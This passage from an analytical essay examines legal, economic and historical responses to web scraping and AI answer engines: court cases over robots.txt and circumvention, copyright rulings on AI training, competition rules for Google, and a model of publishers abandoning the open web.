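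The Rustock seizure supports Klensin's view more strongly than CAN-SPAM undermines it. Researchers didn't need a judge's permission to study how Rustock worked, but seizing its servers required a court order. Microsoft didn't have to identify Rustock's owners first, because it could sue unnamed defendants and seize equipment they depended on in the United States.

### Whether ignoring robots.txt breaks the law

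American copyright law forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. In December 2025, a judge ruled that robots.txt was not such a measure. The publisher Ziff Davis then tried to strengthen its claim against OpenAI by alleging that the company had encouraged websites to use robots.txt before reprogramming its crawler to ignore the file.

The judge rejected this attempt three days after the first ruling. In Stein (2025), *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, he reasoned that robots.txt has no effect unless a crawler's creator chooses to obey it. Because that would be true even if OpenAI had promised to obey and then changed its mind, he didn't need to decide whether the allegation was accurate.

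A site owner may have a stronger claim under contract law. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site about 100,000 times in breach of its user agreement, and is also suing for trespass and unfair competition. Anthropic wanted a federal court to treat the case as a copyright dispute, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused and returned it to a California state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

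That decision doesn't settle whether Anthropic did anything wrong, but it matters for publishers because fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, is a defense to copyright claims and not to a breach of contract. A robots.txt file might also be useful evidence in a contract case that the crawler's operator knew the site's owner didn't want the crawler there.

However, courts don't agree on how far state law can reach. Barry Sookman (2025) notes that in the OpenAI case, federal copyright law displaced Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment. The judge in the Reddit case allowed an unjust enrichment claim to continue. The two companies worded their claims differently, but the contrast gives publishers little certainty about what a lawsuit would achieve.

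The European Union gives robots.txt more legal weight. Since 2019, its copyright rules have included an exception that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. A crawler's operator can't rely on this exception if the crawler ignores a valid reservation. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice promised to follow robots.txt.

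The meaning of "machine-readable" is still open to argument. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that terms written in ordinary language might be enough, since software could now interpret them. In December 2025, an appeals court in the same case took a narrower view, at least for images copied in 2021.

### Lawsuits over getting past a block

A technical barrier might seem to deserve more legal protection than a request in robots.txt. Google's SearchGuard sends a small program to a visitor's browser to test whether the visitor is human. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, disguises automated searches as human ones and sells the results. Google sued SerpApi for circumventing SearchGuard.

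On 20 July 2026, a judge in California dismissed the case. She reasoned that many search results contain nothing that copyright protects, and that for those that do, such as results with licensed pictures, Google hadn't alleged that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*).

The judge in Google's scraping suit against SerpApi dismissed the rest of the case on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint, Schwartz reports in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

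Meanwhile, Reddit had sued SerpApi and Perplexity in New York for taking its posts from Google's results. At the end of July, the judge there ruled that SearchGuard does control access to online works and let the main claims proceed (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). He dismissed another claim because SearchGuard can keep a visitor out but can't control what happens to the content afterwards (Loeb & Loeb, 2026).

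So Reddit has got further than Google with a claim about Google's software. Masnick objects that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. The case was ongoing in November, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. Higher courts may resolve the disagreement.

If the New York ruling stands, publishers will have a legal reason to replace polite requests with technical barriers, since they could sue anybody who gets past the barriers. The added barriers could make the arms race worse.

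Because federal hacking law forbids unauthorized access to computers, AI agents also raise the question of who is accessing a site when an agent visits it. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports that an appeals court ruled in August that it is a person, not the agent. It can be hard to say which person, since one company may have built the agent and someone else may have told it to act.

### Copyright and AI training

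In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about training on books, but on limited grounds. The judge in Anthropic's case found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Meta won its case largely because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge suggested that authors with better evidence could often win.

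A payment of $3,000 per work is 300,000 times the one-cent licence in the earlier example. A company that cared only about money would therefore prefer the licence if its chance of having to pay $3,000 for each article was more than one in 300,000. But the settlement concerned pirated books, while most websites send their pages to anyone who requests them. It also covered only books with registered copyrights, and few bloggers register their posts.

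Whether AI training is fair use was still unsettled in September 2026, when the US Justice Department supported OpenAI's fair use defense against the New York Times. Masnick (2026) agrees with the department's analysis in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* and warns that a ruling against OpenAI would also threaten search engines, book scanning and research that analyzes large collections of text.

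Answer engines may have a weaker legal defense if their answers reproduce parts of articles. CNN has sued Perplexity for using its stories, videos and images. Perplexity says it isn't liable for automated responses to users' questions (Law360, *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*).

### Competition rules for Google

Competition law can help publishers without a ruling that Google infringed their copyright. In October 2025, the UK's competition regulator decided that Google had enough lasting power over search to need special rules. The regulator's later order led to the opt-out that lets publishers keep their text out of AI Overviews while staying in search. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI answers on unfair terms.

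Few sites have used the British opt-out, probably because a site that withdraws loses its place to a competitor. A statutory licence could avoid this problem by letting AI companies use publishers' work for a royalty set by law. Every publisher would be paid without having to withdraw first, and an AI company would owe the royalty whether or not its crawler had evaded a block. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) recommends such a licence with a right to opt out, and a study for the European Parliament also favors statutory licensing. A committee of the British House of Lords instead wants the government to rule out a copyright exception for training.

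A royalty works only if someone can measure what AI companies use. The Lords committee noted that these companies disclose so little that owners struggle to find out whether their work has been used.

### Lawsuits against ad blockers

Publishers have also gone to court against ad blockers, mostly without success. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that Adblock Plus wasn't unfair competition, even though its maker charged large companies to let their ads through. Axel Springer, the publisher that lost that case, then argued instead that blockers infringe copyright by changing a web page's code in the browser. In July 2025, the same court sent that claim back to a lower court for further examination.

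### When law ends a contest and when it moves it

A law is most likely to end a contest if the authorities can identify who is responsible, detect the breach, and impose an expected penalty larger than the gain. The cases so far meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Conduct | Can they identify who did it? | Can they detect the breach? | Is the expected penalty above the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
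| A Canadian company emails people without consent | Yes | Usually, from complaints | Probably |
| A foreign spammer uses a botnet | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| A known AI company trains on pages against their owners' wishes | Yes | Often not | Unclear while courts disagree |
| An anonymous reseller scrapes through home connections | Rarely | Sometimes | Unlikely |

When one of these conditions fails, people may move the activity instead of stopping it. A company that can't copy pages in one country may copy them in another. Regulators in the first country still have some leverage if the company wants to sell its product there.

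The activity can also move to an intermediary. Perplexity was one of SerpApi's customers, so it could get search results without running the disguised searches itself. Klensin's advice about the beneficiaries of spam applies here too. If buyers were liable for pages they knew a reseller had taken illegally, a company with a reputation and a lot of money to lose would have to care how the reseller got them. Reddit's lawsuit against both companies is one attempt to establish that kind of responsibility.

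Sometimes the parties argue over what a word means. OpenAI can argue that a program fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler, and SerpApi can argue that search results aren't a protected work. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court in California rejected a broad reading of a rule about removing copyright information. A claim under the same section of the law had survived in the New York case against OpenAI (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI*, 2025). Clearer laws would reduce this uncertainty, but legislators can't foresee every new way of using a web page.

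### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can stop useful copying along with the harmful kind. Noble (2026) points out in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* that journalists and researchers depend on automated access to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive to preserve old pages, and shoppers to compare prices. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites, but argues that this doesn't justify closing public pages to automated tools.

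A narrower rule could forbid only disguised crawlers. That would suit archives, which don't need to hide. But it would hinder researchers who test whether a website shows different prices or jobs to different people, because the site might behave differently if it detected the test, so the rule would need an exception for research. EU copyright law already lets research organizations mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. But exceptions can create loopholes, as AI companies' use of Common Crawl's archives suggests.

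Rules meant for spammers or large AI companies may also hurt small businesses. In a 2017 survey cited in an evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 42% of businesses said they had reduced their reliance on electronic marketing, and another 7% said they had stopped it. Some of that marketing was probably unwelcome, but the evaluation found that some small companies couldn't afford the lawyers and technology to comply.

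Rules that require permission can protect established companies from new rivals. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) describes counterclaims which allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access to Reddit in July 2024, while Google kept it under a $60 million deal. The court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Google's search business takes in $60 million in about two hours, while SerpApi's revenue is only a few million dollars a year. Google built its search engine by copying pages without asking, and a newcomer that had to buy permission from every large site might never be able to compete with it.

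## Ending a race by abandonment

A company that can't afford to keep competing can stop. In a contest over content, a spammer may find better work, a search engine may decide that a signal isn't worth defending, or honest users may go elsewhere, leaving nobody to deceive. Honest users keep what they had if only the spammers quit, but otherwise they may lose some or all of it.

### Door-to-door sellers who quit

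In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, Plice and colleagues compare a spam filter to a disconnected doorbell. The American company Fuller Brush had about 30,000 people selling household goods door to door in the 1950s. Plice and colleagues write that this kind of selling disappeared as housewives took jobs and no longer answered the door, but they argue that spammers won't give up in the same way.

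A door-to-door salesman can't reach more people as easily as a spammer can. The Los Angeles Times' *Door-to-Door Sales* follows Paul Karlebach, who sold $600 vacuum cleaners. On a good day he approached about 60 people, gave two of them a 90-minute demonstration and sold one machine, which earned him $75–150. If half as many people had been home, he couldn't have made up for it by knocking on twice as many doors, because he already worked 12 to 14 hours a day. A spammer whose success rate halves, by contrast, can send another 5 million messages for $30.

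Fuller Brush kept relying on full-time salesmen in the 1960s and 1970s, and its revenue fell by half. A few salesmen carried on, including Barry Holden, who had 1,200 regular customers but started work in the late afternoon because almost nobody was home earlier (Los Angeles Times, *Welcome Mat Still Out for Fuller Brush Man*). Other sellers turned to home parties and phone calls. Direct selling of all kinds still brought in $32.67 billion in a year, according to Fortune (2014), which indicates that many sellers had changed their methods rather than quit.

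Abuse explains little of this decline. People left their houses empty to go to work, not to avoid salesmen, so the decline wasn't the end of an arms race. Growing suspicion of strangers also hurt sales, and pushy tactics may have added to that suspicion. For example, one man accepted Karlebach's offer of a free hand-held vacuum without realizing that it came with a full demonstration. Neither article measures how much this distrust mattered.

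### Search engines and the keywords tag

The keywords tag let a site's owner list a page's topics where visitors wouldn't see them. Infoseek and AltaVista began using it in 1996, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major search engines did. Site owners filled it with repeated or misleading words. In an example from Google (2009), Bob puts the name of Alice's company in his own tag.

ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag* records what the four engines did next. Lycos quietly dropped the tag in 1998, Infoseek stopped using it when it went out of business in 2000, and Inktomi kept it as a minor ranking factor. AltaVista gave up the tag in July 2002 and blamed repetition and spam, so abuse clearly explains its decision. Excite had refused to adopt the tag because of the spam, and Google gives abuse as its reason for ignoring it.

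Search engines could easily give up the tag because they had other evidence, such as a page's title, text and the links pointing to it. Once they ignored the tag, stuffing it had no benefit, so this also removed an incentive. But first place in the results was as valuable as before, and publishers turned to manipulating links.

### Usenet and closed comment sections

Usenet is a network of discussion groups whose servers pass copies of messages to one another. Volunteers used to fight spam there by sending servers commands to delete it, but they stopped in April 1998. InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* quotes their spokesman, Chris Lewis, comparing the work to trench warfare, "years of moving the line back and forth a few yards".

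The break was mainly a protest. Internet providers had been relying on the volunteers while doing too little about spam from their own customers, and the volunteers hoped that stopping would force the providers to act.

Many ordinary users eventually left Usenet. Google stopped letting people post to it through Google Groups in February 2024, explaining that users had moved to social media and web forums and that much of what remained was file sharing and spam. John Levine, who runs a Usenet server, partly blamed Google. He wrote in *google groups going away feb 22* (Levine, 2024) that Google Groups sent so much spam that many servers already rejected all its messages.

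Levine also noticed that most of the other spammers had left once people thought Usenet was dead, and that the remaining groups were "quite active and useful". This makes sense if spammers need a larger audience than people need for a conversation. A spammer who needs 1,000 readers to cover the cost of a post will ignore a group of 100, but 100 people can still have a good discussion.

Spam probably explains only part of Usenet's decline. Another participant in Levine's discussion recalled that people had complained about it since about 1987, long before most users left. They also needed somewhere better to go, and spam may have made the alternatives more attractive.

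News sites have closed their comment sections for similar reasons, though here the publisher leaves first. *Killing the Comments* (2021) identified 28 British and American news outlets that had removed comments, and analyzed 15 public statements and five comment policies. The most common stated reason was to reduce incivility and misinformation. The legal news site Above the Law also mentioned its small staff and the toll on moderators, while The Week said that readers now discussed its articles on social media.

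These statements may exaggerate the role of abuse, since it sounds better to blame rude commenters than to admit that moderation cost too much. Thirteen of the outlets published no statement at all. Closing the comments saved the publishers work, but much of the discussion, and presumably the abuse, moved to Facebook and Twitter. (Clarkesworld also closed its doors for a while when chatbot stories overwhelmed its editors.)

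### A model of publishers leaving the open web

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Sylvain Peyronnet models how publishers might respond to answer engines that use their pages without sending visitors. Each publisher has a quality *q* between 0 and 1. It can keep its pages open to crawlers or close them. Four numbers determine its choice:

- *e*, the extraction rate, is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit. An old-fashioned search engine has a rate of 0, and an engine that sends nobody onward has a rate of 1.
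- *r* is the income that visits from search bring per unit of quality when *e* is 0.
- *w* is the income per unit of quality that a closed publisher can earn elsewhere, for example from subscriptions or licences.
- *k* is the fixed cost of leaving.

An open publisher earns *r*(1 − *e*)*q*, and a closed one earns *wq* − *k*. Peyronnet assumes that *k* is less than *w* and *w* less than *r*. Once *e* passes 1 − (*w* − *k*)/*r*, publishers leave if

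*q* > *k* / (*w* − *r*(1 − *e*)).

Suppose that *r* = 1, *w* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.2. No publisher leaves until *e* reaches 0.6. At *e* = 0.8, a publisher of quality 0.9 earns 0.18 by staying open and 0.34 by leaving, while one of quality 0.3 earns 0.06 by staying and would lose 0.02 by leaving. Publishers of quality above 0.5 leave. If quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1, half the publishers leave, and the average quality of the open publishers falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

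The best publishers leave first because they can earn the most elsewhere, while the cost of leaving is the same for everyone. A good newspaper can sell subscriptions, but few people would pay for a site full of copied articles.

Publishers leave sooner when leaving is easier. If *k* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, they start leaving at an extraction rate of 0.5 instead of 0.6. An easy way to block crawlers can therefore help each publisher that uses it and still make the open web worse.

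### When the open collection dies out

Publishers that stay open earn less, so they produce less new material. Peyronnet also assumes that they shift to content that goes out of date sooner, such as live data, because engines get the most from lasting pages. The open collection survives only if new material replaces old material fast enough:

renewal rate = (content produced per unit of income) × *r*(1 − *e*) × (combined quality of open publishers)

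long-run volume = 1 − (loss rate ÷ renewal rate), or zero if this is negative.

Volume is given as a share of the maximum the open web could hold. The table uses the same values of *r*, *w* and *k* as above. The other values come from Peyronnet's example, in which each unit of income produces 1.2 units of content and the loss rate is 0.05 + 0.1*e*.

| Extraction rate | Publishers still open | Their average quality | Renewal rate | Loss rate | Long-run volume |
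|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.134 | 0.115 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |

The collection dies out if the extraction rate stays above about 0.66. The first publishers leave at a rate not much lower than that, and the volume falls steeply between the two points. At 0.8, the remaining half of the publishers can't sustain the collection. Below the threshold, the damage is reversible, since lowering the extraction rate makes the collection larger and better.

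This example shows that gradual pressure could have a sudden effect. Because the numbers are invented, they can't show how close the real web is to such a threshold.

### Why engines approach the threshold or cross it

In the model, an engine's payoff is the extraction rate times the quality and volume of the open collection. A single engine that plans for the long run keeps its extraction rate well below the threshold, because extracting more would leave it too little to extract from.

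Competition weakens this restraint. If one of five engines sends more visitors to publishers, it bears the whole loss, but all five benefit from the better collection. In Peyronnet's example, where *k* is 0.3 and the threshold is about 0.74, a single engine chooses a rate of 0.54. The rate rises to 0.62 with two engines, 0.69 with five and 0.72 with fifty. The collection survives in each case, but the engines' combined payoff shrinks toward zero as their number grows.

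Short-sighted engines can do more damage. Until publishers begin to leave, raising *e* improves today's answers without lowering the collection's quality, so an engine that optimizes only for today's answers raises *e* at least to that point. In the example with *k* = 0.2, a single short-sighted engine would stop there, at 0.6, and the collection would survive. But if each unit of income produced only 0.5 units of content, the threshold would be about 0.57, and the engine would cross it before any publisher left.

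When there are many short-sighted engines, each has too little effect on the collection to have a reason to hold back. In the example with *k* = 0.2, if there are at least 16 engines, each does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do.

Users may not notice the danger either. Peyronnet assumes that, for any given collection, users always prefer more direct answers. But they also suffer when the collection shrinks, so the best extraction rate for them in the long run is below the threshold. A regulator who tracked only users' current satisfaction could therefore encourage engines to extract too much.

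### Questioning the assumptions

The model assumes that search income pays for all new content on the open web, but many people write without pay. If volunteers add 0.2 to the renewal rate in the table, a third of what search income supports when *e* is 0, the collection survives at a quarter of its maximum volume even when the extraction rate is 1.

But volunteers still need readers, and Wikipedia recruits its contributors from its readers. Peyronnet cites Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan for a 15% loss of traffic to Wikipedia articles, but they estimate a loss of about 5% in monthly search traffic. Neither figure measures how many volunteers Wikipedia lost.

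News publishers haven't clearly cut production either. Zhao and Berman found that demand for editorial staff remained stable compared with other jobs, and that publishers moved toward richer formats rather than more text. That change somewhat resembles Peyronnet's shift to short-lived content, but an interactive feature may stay useful for years. The study predates the wide use of AI answers in search, so it can't rule out later cuts.

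Using a single extraction rate ignores large differences between pages. Mann argues that a generated answer can easily replace a recipe or a definition, but not investigative reporting or a multimedia feature. If so, the best publishers may not be the first to leave. With the numbers above, an investigative site of quality 0.9 with an extraction rate of 0.3 would earn 0.63 by staying open and 0.34 by leaving. A recipe site of quality 0.5 with a rate of 0.9 would earn 0.05 by staying and 0.10 by leaving.

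The model also does not include new kinds of publisher. A hotel benefits when an answer engine repeats its prices, even if nobody visits its website. Businesses like this could keep the open web large as independent writers leave, but more of it would be advertising.

Publishers in the model must also either stay open without payment or leave. Paid crawling is a third option, and Amazon now offers it as well as Cloudflare, according to *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026). If engines paid open publishers 0.2 per unit of quality, a fifth of full search income, even the best publisher would have no reason to leave at an extraction rate of 0.8. If the payments financed new content as visits do, the renewal rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.24, and the collection would survive. Peyronnet acknowledges that the model lacks such an option, but he warns that payments alone won't stop competing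 engines from extracting too much.

### Whether publishers are leaving

Publishers began to restrict AI crawlers very quickly. *terms.txt* cites an audit of the web text used for AI training. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of this text restricted by robots.txt rose from almost none to more than 5% overall, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites.

There is also some evidence that the best publishers restrict access first. Peyronnet cites *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) for the finding that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. Restrictions are most common among high-quality news media. Popularity isn't the same as quality, but this pattern fits the model.

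Several of these publishers have withdrawn only partly, an option the model leaves out. The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and Bild were among the news outlets that allowed OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements.

A restriction in robots.txt is also a weak form of leaving, because people can still read the page. Requiring a login or a subscription is a stronger form. Mann writes that paywalls and exclusive licences are "increasingly the norm", but offers no measurements. The counts of robots.txt files can't be used to check this claim, since a site can add a paywall without changing that file.

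Most publishers may still get too much from search to leave. AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on about 40% of American Google searches, so publishers lose roughly 16% of their search visits if all searches would otherwise bring equally many clicks. A publisher whose pages nearly always trigger an Overview could lose 40%. Both losses are below the invented exit point of 60%. Leaving may also do publishers a lot of harm, since large publishers that disallowed AI crawlers seem to have lost traffic.

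That would explain why Liu found almost no sites using Google's opt-out. But the model is hard to test, because it predicts that publishers leave only once extraction reaches a certain level, and nobody knows what that level is. So a lack of departures today is weak evidence that publishers will stay.

Peyronnet cites research finding that publishers' opt-outs have so far not harmed AI models' general knowledge, but that withdrawals by major publishers have harmed the models' knowledge of specialized fields. An engine can find many pages about a famous battle, but perhaps only a few good ones about a rare disease.

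### Why leaving may not solve the problem

Plice and colleagues use "capitulation" for the steps that email users might take if filters failed, such as accepting mail only by prior arrangement or requiring senders to pay. These steps might end the contest with spammers, but they would also end the free and anonymous email that users were defending.

A publisher that closes its pages makes a similar trade. In the model, the publisher of quality 0.9 earns 0.90 when search engines send it all its visits. Its earnings fall to 0.18 when answer engines keep 80% of the value, and rise to 0.34 after it leaves. Leaving is its best choice, but it recovers less than a quarter of the earnings it lost.

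When a publisher puts its articles behind a paywall, its readers may lose more than it does. Someone who used to find the articles through a search must now subscribe or go without, and archives and researchers may lose access too. But a scraper can buy one subscription and copy the articles, so the publisher may still have to watch for suspicious accounts.
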